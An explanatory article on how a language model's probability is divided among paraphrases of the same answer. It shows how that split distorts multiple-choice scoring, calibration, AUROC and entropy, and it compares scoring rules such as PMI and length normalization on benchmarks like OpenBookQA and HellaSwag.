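# How Splitting Probability Across Paraphrases Distorts Measures of Language-Model Confidence and Truthfulness

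## How a language model's probability is divided among wordings

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Chatbots use these probabilities to produce replies, and researchers use them as evidence of what a model has learned and how sure it is of an answer. This evidence can mislead because the model assigns probabilities to exact strings of characters, and most facts can be worded in several ways. For example, "USA" and "United States" are different strings that name the same country. Each string receives only part of the probability that the model gives to the answer, so anyone who looks at a single string will underestimate the answer's probability and may conclude that the model is ignorant or unsure when it is neither.

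### Tokens and the probability of a string

Language models process text as tokens, which may be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. An English token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. A model may encode "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front as different tokens because their capitalization or spacing differs.

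At each point in a text the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole string is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(end | x, y)

Here x is the question, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer y, and "end" is a symbol that marks the end of the text. Suppose each word is one token, and after "What is the capital of France?" a model assigns probability 0.2 to "It's", then 0.9 to "Paris", then 0.8 to "end". The string "It's Paris" has probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144.

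Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, define a language model as a probability distribution over complete strings, so the probabilities of all complete strings must sum to one. The end symbol lets the product above meet this requirement. At the first step, the model divides a total of 1 among the possible first tokens and the option of stopping at once. At each later step, it divides the share of each unfinished string among the possible next tokens and the option of stopping. The finished strings can therefore total less than one only if some probability goes to texts that never finish. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, give a toy example with a two-letter alphabet in which one letter, once written, repeats forever; its finite strings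 total only one third. But they also proved that language models built on the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and nearly all its successors, never lose probability in this way. The probabilities such a model gives to all the complete answers to a question therefore sum to one, so a higher probability for one wording leaves less for the others.

The formula is a slight approximation. The same characters can correspond to several token sequences ("hello" might be one token, or "he" followed by "llo"), and an exact calculation would add up the probabilities of them all, which scorers almost never do. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated that the resulting gap in log-likelihood is at most 0.5% in most cases, though larger for text with long, complex words. The choice of vocabulary before training matters more.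 Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, compared words that just made it into a model's vocabulary with words that just missed. They estimated that having its own token raises a word's probability about 2.7 times in models of 850 million parameters, and up to 17 times in small ones. A wording's probability therefore depends partly on engineering decisions unrelated to the fact it expresses.

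### Wordings and meaning classes

A wording, or surface form, is one exact string that expresses an answer. A meaning class is the set of all strings that give the same answer to a given question. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) defines two strings as belonging to the same class if each implies the other in the context of the question. The context matters because "Paris" asserts nothing on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it is equivalent to "The capital of France is Paris". The class probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings in the class, and a wording's share is its own probability divided by that sum.

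*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named the problem. In its example, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) is asked "What is the most populous nation in North America?" and assigns high probability to "USA", "United States" and "United States of America". If a tester offers "USA" and "Canada" as options, "USA" gets the higher probability. If the tester replaces "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets the higher probability, because "U.S. of A." is a rare way to write the name and receives a tiny share of the probability that the model spreads across all names for the United States.

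Surface-form competition is this division of a class's probability among its wordings, which leaves each with less than the total. Holtzman and colleagues (2021) use the term a little more loosely. Another of their examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the correct option is "Whirlpool bath". Much of the probability goes to "Bathtub", which is also a good answer but not really a synonym. A listed option can therefore lose probability to unlisted correct answers as well as to other wordings of itself, and its probability alone doesn't show which has happened. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) still treats surface-form competition as a critical consideration for any evaluation based on probabilities, and guards against it with consistent formatting and leading spaces.

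### What goes wrong when one string stands for an answer

The effect is clearest in multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model gives the United States a total probability of 0.60, split into 0.35 for "United States", 0.24 for "USA" and 0.01 for "U.S. of A.", and gives "Canada" 0.05. If the only options are "U.S. of A." and "Canada", then "Canada" scores five times as high, even though the model gives the United States twelve times as much probability as Canada.

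Researchers also interpret a probability as a degree of confidence. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the problem with this interpretation using two hypothetical sets of answers to the question about the capital of France, both with the same string probabilities.

| Strings and their probabilities | Class probability of Paris |
|---|---|
| "Paris" 0.5, "Rome" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.9 |

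In the first row the model is torn between two cities. In the second it is nearly settled on one and undecided only about how to phrase it. Somebody who looks up the probability of "Paris" finds 0.5 either way. (Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, measures how spread out the probability is over meanings and does tell the rows apart.)

Systems often use a confidence score to decide whether to answer. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) analyses a rule under which a system accepts an answer when its confidence reaches a set threshold. If the score is the string probability and the threshold is 0.8, the system answers in neither row of the table, though it should answer in the second. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 does not help, because the system then answers in both rows, and no other threshold on this score would make it answer only in the second.

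### Scoring option strings and scoring letters

How much this splitting affects a multiple-choice test depends on what the tester scores. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the two usual methods with the question "Which option best describes a renewable energy source?" and the options "Coal", "Oil", "Solar" and "Natural Gas". In option-string scoring, which many papers call cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question. The tester appends the text of each option in turn and picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. In letter scoring, the prompt also lists the options, labelled A to D, and the tester compares the model's probabilities for the four letters.

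Surface-form competition distorts option-string scoring because this method scores the exact text of the option. The method also penalizes long options, since each further token multiplies in another number below one. Testers commonly correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the option's length, or they use PMI scoring, which measures how much the question raises an option's probability above its level without the question. The scoring formula in Holtzman and colleagues leaves out the end symbol, so it gives the probability that the model's output *begins* with the option. This reduces the competition slightly, because the score for "United States" then includes the probability of "United States of America", though not that of "USA".

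Letter scoring stops an option's wording from splitting its score, but the option's position can distort the score instead. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested small models on HaluEval, whose questions each pair a correct answer with an invented one. Under letter scoring, SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, scored 97.5% when the correct answer came first and 0.5% when it came second, because it chose the first option nearly every time. Under option-string scoring it scored 47.6%, about the same as guessing.

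The two methods can disagree widely in larger models too. Across the 22 models that Lee and colleagues tested, average accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was 89.1% by letter and 62.6% by option string. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a passage, the order reversed, with 34.4% by letter and 70.8% by option string. Divided probability is not the only possible cause of the ARC-Easy gap. Letter scoring also shows the model all the options, and some questions make little sense without them ("Which of the following…", or an option such as "None of the above"). Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of task.

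The choice of scoring method also depends on the kind of model. A base model is trained only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow instructions. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) found that option-string scoring gives more informative results for small base models, but that letter scoring becomes more competitive as models grow. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of commonsense reasoning in more than 100 languages, uses option probabilities for base models and has instruction-tuned models write out an answer. Distortions of option-string scores therefore bear most directly on base models and on decisions developers make while a model is still in training. Showing that these distortions also affect finished chatbots would require separate evidence.

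### Calibration, reliability diagrams and AUROC

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Researchers check this with a reliability diagram, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots the share correct in each bin against that confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) gives the examples of a bin at 50% confidence with 40% correct, which falls below the diagonal (overconfidence), and a bin at 60% with 70% correct, which falls above it (underconfidence).

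When probability is divided among wordings, a model's points can land too high on a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. Suppose a model gives one meaning a probability of 0.9 on each of a set of questions and is right nine times in ten. If the researcher records only the 0.5 that falls on one wording, this well-calibrated model looks badly underconfident. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, avoid this by measuring semantic confidence, the probability of the most likely meaning class. They estimate it by sampling many answers and grouping those that mean the same. Questions with lettered answers don't need this step, since the entire answer is one token.

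AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. As *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains, 0.5 corresponds to a random ranking, and the measure ignores the scale of the scores. Halving every confidence score would ruin a model's calibration but not change its AUROC. Splitting probability across wordings can change AUROC, however, because it lowers some answers' scores more than others. A correct answer with a class probability of 0.9 spread equally over three wordings scores 0.3 on each, so it ranks below a wrong answer to another question that has only one wording and a probability of 0.4.

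### Rewording the answer, rewording the question

This section concerns paraphrases of the answer. Language models are also sensitive to how a question is phrased, but that is a separate problem with its own large literature. Rewording the question gives the model a new input, for which it computes a new distribution that again sums to one, whereas a reworded answer competes with the original for probability within the same distribution. Holtzman and colleagues made this distinction between inputs and outputs in 2021. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) describe it as the difference between how to ask and what is scored, and argue that researchers have neglected the latter.

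The multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a widely used truthfulness benchmark, compares a model's probabilities for fixed true and false answers. Abbas and colleagues describe such tests as measuring a model's preference among given answers rather than what it would write on its own. If the true answer uses unusual words and the false one uses familiar words, a model can lose the point even when most of its probability is on the truth, in wordings that the test does not list. Janeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that has seen mostly Brazilian Portuguese and so favours *ônibus* for "bus" over the European *autocarro*. It will score lower on a test that lists only *autocarro*. The error can also raise a model's score when the false answer is the one with unusual wording.

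## When divided probability can change a choice or a confidence score

Dividing an answer's probability among its wordings is not always harmful. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 will usually still answer a multiple-choice question correctly, even if the listed wording receives only half of that probability. An identity from probability theory shows when the division changes a choice or reverses the order of two confidence scores.

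### Class probability and wording share

Suppose that each complete answer s belongs to exactly one meaning class c. To produce s, the model has to produce an answer from class c and word it as s, so the chain rule of probability gives

P(s | x) = P(c | x) × P(s | c, x)

Here x is the question, P(c | x) is the class probability and P(s | c, x) is the wording share. For example, if a model gives the answer Paris a probability of 0.9 and words it as just "Paris" five times in nine, the probability of that string is 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.

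The identity holds only if the strings are complete, including the end symbol, so that the class sum counts no answer twice, and if no string belongs to two classes. In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that a string could have more than one meaning but, like Kuhn and colleagues, assume that each belongs to a single class. This assumption fails for an ambiguous reply such as "Georgia", which could name a country or an American state. To get the probability of that string, we multiply the probability of each meaning by the probability of the string given that meaning, then add the results.

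The total probability of a meaning, or class probability, can change independently of how that probability is divided among phrasings. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a hypothetical clinical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" express the same assessment of a patient. Under one prompt, the two phrases receive probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15. Under a reworded prompt with the same information, they receive 0.20 and 0.40. The class probability is 0.60 both times, but a tester who tracked only "urgent review" would report that the model had become much less likely to call the case urgent.

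Dixon also warns that the class probability still describes the model's language and may not match the chance that the patient's case is urgent. In the same example, calibration against known cases might change the 0.60 to 0.51. Summing over wordings removes the effect of phrasing, but not any bias in the probability the model assigns to the answer itself.

A rare wording, such as "U.S. of A.", or a long one has a smaller wording share, which lowers the string's probability. (An obscure answer may also have a low class probability, but testers want to measure that.) A longer wording has more places where the model could have phrased things differently. If a sentence has ten such places, with two equally likely choices at each, it has 1,024 versions, and each has a share below 0.1%. Their total probability is unaffected, because whatever one version loses another gains. Holtzman and colleagues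 concluded that scoring tests by string favours answers with fewer paraphrases.

The common correction divides an option's log-probability by its length in tokens. This amounts to taking a root of the option's whole probability, so it changes the class probability as well as the wording share. Suppose a wrong option is a ten-token book title that can be worded only one way, and the model gives it a probability of 0.01. Its length-corrected score is the tenth root of 0.01, or 0.63. A right option with one token and a probability of 0.60 scores 0.60, so the wrong option is chosen even though the right one is sixty times as probable.

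Differences in message can also distort tests of a model's knowledge of grammar, as Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) discuss in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave the faulty "The moon emerge" more probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon. The researchers therefore compare sentences that convey the same message and differ by one error. Across 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs, the log-probabilities of the correct and faulty versions rose and fell together, as they should if the message accounts for much of a string's probability. A tester of factual knowledge would instead need options that differ in meaning but have equal wording shares. The tester can't ensure this just by reading the options, because the shares depend on the model and the question.

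### A choice that flips

The question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water shows how divided probability can lead to a wrong choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "Bathtub" 0.45, "Bath" 0.12 and "Whirlpool bath" 0.03. If we count all three as one answer for now, as Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) do in their version of the example in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, the right answer has a probability of 0.60. But of the three wordings, the test lists only "Whirlpool bath". It also lists "Puddle", which has 0.10 and no other wording, so "Puddle" scores higher than the right answer.

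| Listed option | Class probability | Wording share | String probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Whirlpool bath" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| "Puddle" | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Option-string scoring picks "Puddle", although the model gives six times as much total probability to answers that name some kind of bath. If the author of the test had written "Bath" as the correct option, it would have scored 0.12 against 0.10 for "Puddle", and the same model would have answered correctly.

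The wrong option wins when its advantage in wording share is larger than the right option's advantage in class probability. Here the wording shares differ by a factor of 20 and the class probabilities by a factor of six. If "Puddle" also had a share of 0.05, it would score 0.005 against 0.03, and the model would choose correctly even though more of its probability would go to unlisted wordings. A model can therefore rank the options correctly despite heavy surface-form competition, as long as the competition affects them all about equally.

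Wiegreffe and colleagues define the amount of competition as each listed option's class probability minus its string probability, summed over the options. This is 0.57 in the table and 0.665 in the harmless variant. They also define a competition-free choice, the option whose whole class is most probable. Computing it requires knowing every string in every class, which they concede is rarely possible because a model's vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens and many are partial synonyms. A tester can still add up the probabilities of the listed options, which gives an upper limit on how far competition could have altered the choice.

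### A ranking that flips

Unequal wording shares can also put two questions in the wrong order of confidence, as in the earlier AUROC example. Suppose question 1 has the answer from that example, whose class probability of 0.9 is split equally among three wordings, and question 2 has an answer with a class probability of 0.5 in a single wording. Their string probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose also that the class probabilities are calibrated, a property for which Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation in base models. A system that ranks by string probability and may answer only one question will choose question 2 and be right half the time, although it would be right nine times in ten on question 1. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call this loss "ranking error". It is the accuracy on the questions that a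 perfect ranking would select minus the accuracy on those that the actual score selects, which here is 0.4.

Developers usually correct inaccurate confidence scores by fitting a function that maps each score to the observed rate of correct answers. The standard functions, such as Platt scaling, are monotone, meaning that a higher input never produces a lower output. A monotone function cannot correct the order of these two questions, because it would have to raise 0.3 to 0.9 while leaving 0.5 unchanged.

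Non-monotone functions do not solve the problem either. Suppose the answer to a question 3 has a class probability of 0.3, all in a single wording. Questions 1 and 3 then have the same string probability, so any function of it must return the same result for both, though the correct values are 0.9 and 0.3. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the best-fitting function returns 0.6 for both. This is calibrated, because six in ten of these answers are right, but it does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Dividing each string probability by its wording share would work. A single function could do that if all answers had the same share, but the share varies by question and cannot be determined from the string probability.

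*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) shows the limit of recalibration for a different kind of score, the confidence a model states as a number. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the best-fitting correction compressed stated confidences between 0.5 and 1.0 to a range of about 0.50 to 0.62. It did not change how the answers ranked by confidence or the error rate at any given fraction of questions answered. Rabanser and Papernot reach nearly the same conclusion for classifiers in general, except that temperature scaling, a popular method that adjusts all of a classifier's class scores together, can swap the order of some close cases. These swaps do not help here because temperature scaling uses no information about which strings share a meaning.

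To rank answers more accurately, a system needs a score that uses more than one string's probability, such as one based on repeated sampling. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about another model's internal activity, asks each question twenty times and uses the share of the most common answer as the confidence score. In the example above, the answer to question 1 would appear about 18 times in 20 and the answer to question 2 about 10 times. These estimates are rough, with standard errors of about 0.07 and 0.11, but they would nearly always rank the two answers correctly. Rough estimates are a bigger problem for a system that sets its threshold by how harmful a wrong answer would be, because it needs accurate scores as well as the right order. Sampling doesn't require a list of wordings in advance, but someone still has to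 decide which samples give the same answer.

Another approach keeps the wording fixed and changes the prompt. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, score the same claim twice, once after a description of factual statements and once after a description of non-factual ones, and subtract the second log-probability from the first. If rare words lower both by the same amount, their effect cancels. Under simplifying assumptions, including equal average errors in the two log-probabilities, they prove that

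calibration error ≤ σ√(1 − ρ) / (2√2)

where σ is the spread of the error in each log-probability and ρ is the correlation between the two errors. A correlation of 0.9 cuts this bound to about a third of its value at zero correlation.

On 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, the contrast had an average AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.644 for the claim's log-likelihood alone. The improvement could come from wording effects cancelling out, but it could also arise because the two descriptions direct the model toward the question of truth. Asking the model about the claim and comparing its probabilities for "True" and "False" worked about as well (0.694).

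### Uncertainty about meaning and uncertainty about wording

The same reasoning applies to entropy, which measures how spread out a whole distribution is. Entropy is the average of −log P over the possible outcomes, and it is zero when one outcome has all the probability. Taking logarithms of the identity above turns the product into a sum:

−log P(s | x) = −log P(c | x) − log P(s | c, x)

Averaging this over all the strings that the model could produce gives

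H(strings) = H(classes) + H(strings | classes)

H(strings) is the entropy when every string counts as a separate outcome. H(classes) is the semantic entropy. H(strings | classes) is the average uncertainty about wording that remains once the meaning is known.

The example from Kuhn and colleagues with "Paris" at 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1 makes a good check. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, the entropy over the three strings is 0.943. The two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and their entropy is 0.325. Within the Paris class the shares are 5/9 and 4/9, with an entropy of 0.687, and weighting this by the class probability of 0.9 gives 0.618. London has one wording and adds nothing. The sum works out:

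0.943 = 0.325 + 0.618

About two-thirds of the apparent uncertainty is about whether to write "It's". If "Rome" replaces "It's Paris", each string gives a different answer, so the wording term is zero and all 0.943 nats are uncertainty about the capital.

The wording term cannot be negative, so the entropy over meanings never exceeds the entropy over strings, a result that *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) states as a lemma. String entropy can therefore overstate a model's uncertainty about meaning but never understate it. The size of the overstatement differs between questions, so a more certain answer can have the higher string entropy. A model that puts all its probability on Paris, spread evenly over four wordings, has a string entropy of 1.386 nats. A model that splits its probability evenly between two cities, with one wording each, has a string entropy of 0.693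 nats.

Removing the wording term does not make entropy a measure of truth, because a model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood can have a semantic entropy near zero. Aichberger and colleagues show that semantic entropy, the spread of a model's own distribution over meanings, is one of two parts of the model's total uncertainty. The other part measures how far that distribution lies from those of other models that the training data would also support.

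### Paraphrases that carry different information

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) objects to the idea that paraphrases should be equally probable. The dispute arose over comparisons between languages, in which researchers judge how well models handle each language by the probabilities the models give to translated sentences. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, argue that these scores depend on form as well as meaning. They repeat a hypothetical example in which a Spanish model has a perplexity (a per-token measure where lower is better) of 20 on a sentence about playing chess. An English model has 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess", so the choice of translation decides which model looks better. They reason that if the scores measured meaning, paraphrases within a language should score about the same.

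*Apples to Apples?* replies that there is no theoretical reason to expect this, because paraphrases carry different amounts of information. "Do you know how to play chess" is about whether someone knows the rules. "Can you play chess" could be about that, about whether the person has a board, or about whether a game would be socially acceptable. The paper suggests calling such sentences "quasi-paraphrases". It argues that even "I threw the box to John" and "I threw John the box" may not be fully equivalent, whereas Hu and colleagues think a similar pair arguably describes the same event.

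The objection is sound for paraphrases, but the argument about divided probability does not require them to be equally likely. In the bath example, the wordings had probabilities of 0.45, 0.12 and 0.03. The argument needs only the total probability of the class. The identity also accounts for both kinds of extra information. Two strings belong to different classes if they differ in a way that matters to the answer, while a difference in phrasing alone is reflected in the wording share.

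The harder problem is deciding which differences matter, because that depends on the question. "She can play chess" and "She knows how to play chess" give the same answer to "Has Maria learned any board games?" but different answers to "Could Maria join our game at three?" In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) therefore count two replies as equivalent only if they give the same factual answer to the question asked. Dixon requires researchers to specify in advance how to group replies for their application, and notes that the language model does not supply this grouping.

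Whether splitting probability flipped a choice can depend on which strings are grouped as the same answer, so anyone who blames a wrong choice on synonyms has to defend the grouping. A bathtub and a whirlpool bath are much the same to someone who wants to get wet, but not to a plumber taking an order. Removing "Bathtub" from the class in the earlier example lowers the right answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.15, which is still above the 0.10 for "Puddle". Removing "Bath" too leaves only 0.03, in which case the test has correctly recorded that the model gives a whirlpool bath less probability than a puddle.

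### How unequal the shares are in practice

The algebra holds for any distribution, so the size of the wording effect in real models has to be measured. Wording shares might be nearly equal across options or differ a thousandfold. Some measurements by Janeiro and colleagues suggest that the effect is large for single strings but mostly similar for right and wrong options. They compared each listed option with its most probable paraphrase. For a model with 1 billion parameters on ARC-Easy in English, the paraphrase's log-likelihood was higher by an average of 1.50 for right options and 1.79 for wrong ones. An increase of 1.5 multiplies a probability by about 4.5, so the listed wordings were often far from the most probable ones. But if two options gain equally, the choice between them stays the same, and across three model sizes and two languages, the average gains for right and wrong options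 typically differed by less than 0.3.

The small differences still affected accuracy. It fell by 1.9 points in the ARC-Easy case, where wrong options gained more. It rose by 4.0 points in one test on a Spanish version of ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, where right options gained slightly more (1.83 versus 1.71).

Averages can also hide large differences on single questions, because those differences can cancel out. *Apples to Apples?* found this when it compared English sentences with two independent German translations. The ranking of the two languages was unstable in samples of up to 100 sentences and settled at around 500. Differences may also cancel out across a benchmark with hundreds of questions, provided the wrong options are not worded more naturally than the right ones. They cannot cancel out in a confidence score for a single answer, which depends on that answer's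 wording share.

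## Experiments that change the scoring rule and keep the options

The direct remedy for divided probability is to add up the probabilities of every wording of an answer, but nobody can list all the wordings. An easier remedy is to change only the formula that turns probabilities into a choice, keeping the model, questions and options the same. In 2021, Holtzman and colleagues compared several such formulas on the same tests, and accuracy sometimes changed by more than twenty points. They attributed most of the gain to reduced competition between wordings, but that claim needs its own evidence.

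### Four rules for choosing an option

Their main example is the bath question from CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. The question's four options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle".

The simplest rule is raw probability, which picks the option y with the highest P(y | x), where x is the question. A second rule is the length correction described earlier, the average log-likelihood per token:

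score(y) = log P(y | x) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the option. OpenAI used this rule for most of the multiple-choice tests in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed domain-conditional PMI (pointwise mutual information), the version of PMI scoring that most later work follows:

score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | d)

The text d, which they call a domain premise, indicates what kind of answer should follow but leaves out the question. For CommonsenseQA it is "? the answer is:", and for questions about causes it is "because". They needed it because their estimates of an option's probability without context varied wildly. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not been trained to produce fragments of documents without context, and many quiz answers are very rare on the web. OpenAI had already tried a similar division for GPT-3, with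 "Answer:" or "A:" as the context, but reported it only for the ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE tests, where it had raised accuracy on development questions.

The invented numbers from the earlier bath example show how these three rules can disagree. Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has four tokens and "Puddle" has two, and that their probabilities after "? the answer is:" alone are 0.0001 and 0.002, respectively.

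| Rule | "Whirlpool bath" | "Puddle" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.03 | 0.10 | "Puddle" |
| Average log-likelihood | log 0.03 / 4 = −0.88 | log 0.10 / 2 = −1.15 | "Whirlpool bath" |
| PMI | 0.03 / 0.0001 = 300 | 0.10 / 0.002 = 50 | "Whirlpool bath" |

The question makes "Whirlpool bath" 300 times as probable and "Puddle" only 50 times as probable, so PMI scoring picks "Whirlpool bath". Averaging over tokens also picks it, but only because the answers differ in token count. If "Puddle" also had four tokens, its average would be −0.58 and averaging would pick it instead.

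The fourth rule, contextual calibration, comes from Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*. They asked GPT-3 to label film reviews as Positive or Negative after two solved examples, then put "N/A" where the review should be. An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%. The correction has the general form

q = softmax(Wp + b)

where p lists the probabilities of the labels. Zhao and colleagues set b to zero and made W a diagonal matrix whose entries are 1 divided by each label's probability under the "N/A" input. The softmax function keeps the order of its inputs, so the rule picks the label with the largest ratio of ordinary probability to "N/A" probability. With two labels this amounts to moving a threshold: the model now has to give Positive more than 61.8%, instead of more than 50%, before the tester counts its answer as Positive.

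Contextual calibration and PMI scoring are therefore similar. Both divide by a prior, the probability an answer has before the model sees the real question, and they differ mainly in the text that replaces the question. PMI scoring is easier to apply when the options change between questions. Either method can estimate this prior poorly. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives an example from a task about whether a sentence answers a question. Replacing both the sentence and the question with "N/A" biased the model towards "entailment", possibly because "N/A" does follow from "N/A".

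### Accuracy on sixteen tests

Holtzman and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 125 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and four of GPT-3, from 2.7 billion to 175 billion, on 16 splits of 13 datasets. They did no further training, and in the main experiment they gave the models no solved examples. Nine of the splits have options that change with each question, and seven have a fixed set of labels such as "yes" and "no". As a check, the researchers also scored each option by its prior alone, which ignores the question.

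These are some of the results for the 175-billion-parameter model, as percentages correct. Guessing would give 20% on CommonsenseQA and about 25% on the others.

| Test | Prior alone | Raw | Averaged | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
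| HellaSwag | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the same model's accuracy rose from 33.2% to 58.0% without any change to what it had read or computed about the question. Judged by the raw score alone, GPT-3 would seem to know much less science. Across all the tests, PMI scoring was best or tied for best on at least 62.5% of the splits at every model size. It also beat contextual calibration in 13 of 15 comparisons, but for these Holtzman and colleagues used accuracies published by Zhao and colleagues, which cover only five of the splits, all with fixed labels.

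On SST-2, the film-review test, PMI scoring had a higher average accuracy than raw scoring over 15 prompts for all eight models, so its advantage did not depend on one prompt. For the largest model, the gap was only 2.3 points (74.8% versus 72.5%), while accuracy varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 14 to 16 points. When the researchers added four solved examples, PMI scoring was still more accurate on CommonsenseQA, but raw scoring was more accurate on SST-2 for two models.

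Later work suggests that the best rule depends more on the dataset than on the model. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, compared four rules on 15 models released after GPT-3, with five solved examples in each prompt. PMI scoring was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA. On HellaSwag the winner for all 15 was an average per character. ARC-Easy was less stable: raw scoring had won there for all eight models in 2021, but the per-character average now won for 13 of the 15. (A 1-billion-parameter English model that Janeiro and colleagues tested in 2026 went back to the old pattern, with 71.6% under raw scoring and 61.2% under PMI.)

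*OLMES* therefore assigns a rule to each dataset, and *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) likewise uses PMI for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA but not for the rest. This is sensible, but the high accuracy of the chosen rules is weak evidence about its causes, because testers choose the rules largely for that accuracy. Developers also want more from a rule than accuracy. Qian and colleagues found that PMI scores separated 2-billion-parameter models from chance more clearly than the alternatives did, but rose less reliably during training. In larger models, PMI no longer gave a clearer separation from chance.

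### Why PMI scoring loses on some tests

The prior-only column helps explain the failures. On HellaSwag, GPT-3 chose the right ending 43.5% of the time without seeing the passage, so the prior carries information about the right answer that PMI scoring divides out.

Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the test's wrong endings, which an early language model wrote. Many of them stay on topic but read strangely, so an ending's internal coherence matters more than its fit with the passage. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) support this with a later audit in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* When they removed the passage or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" filler, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as an annotator, they found grammatical errors or typos among the wrong endings in 68.6% of questions, and in 24.1% of the correct endings.

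The audit also casts some doubt on the 77.2% for averaging, because some of the gain may come from the length of the correct endings in HellaSwag. Text becomes more predictable as it goes on, so long endings tend to have a higher average per token than short ones, and the correct endings are often the longer ones. With averaging, Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% of the time otherwise.

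ARC-Easy consists of questions that a simple program based on search or word association could answer. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the right answers, such as one about ocean water that "evaporates and then condenses in the air". Such phrases are probable even before the question is given, so dividing by the prior penalizes them. The third failure was BoolQ, a set of hard yes-or-no questions about a passage. Always giving the more common answer scores 62.2%, and only the largest model did better, with 62.5% under raw or averaged scoring and 64.0% under PMI.

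OpenBookQA is the opposite of HellaSwag. The prior alone scores 10.6%, well below chance, so the right option usually has a low prior probability, which gives an advantage to a rule that divides by the prior. COPA, a test of causes and effects with two options per question, is one exception to the pattern. The prior alone scores 56.0% there, slightly above chance, but PMI scoring still gained four points over raw scoring.

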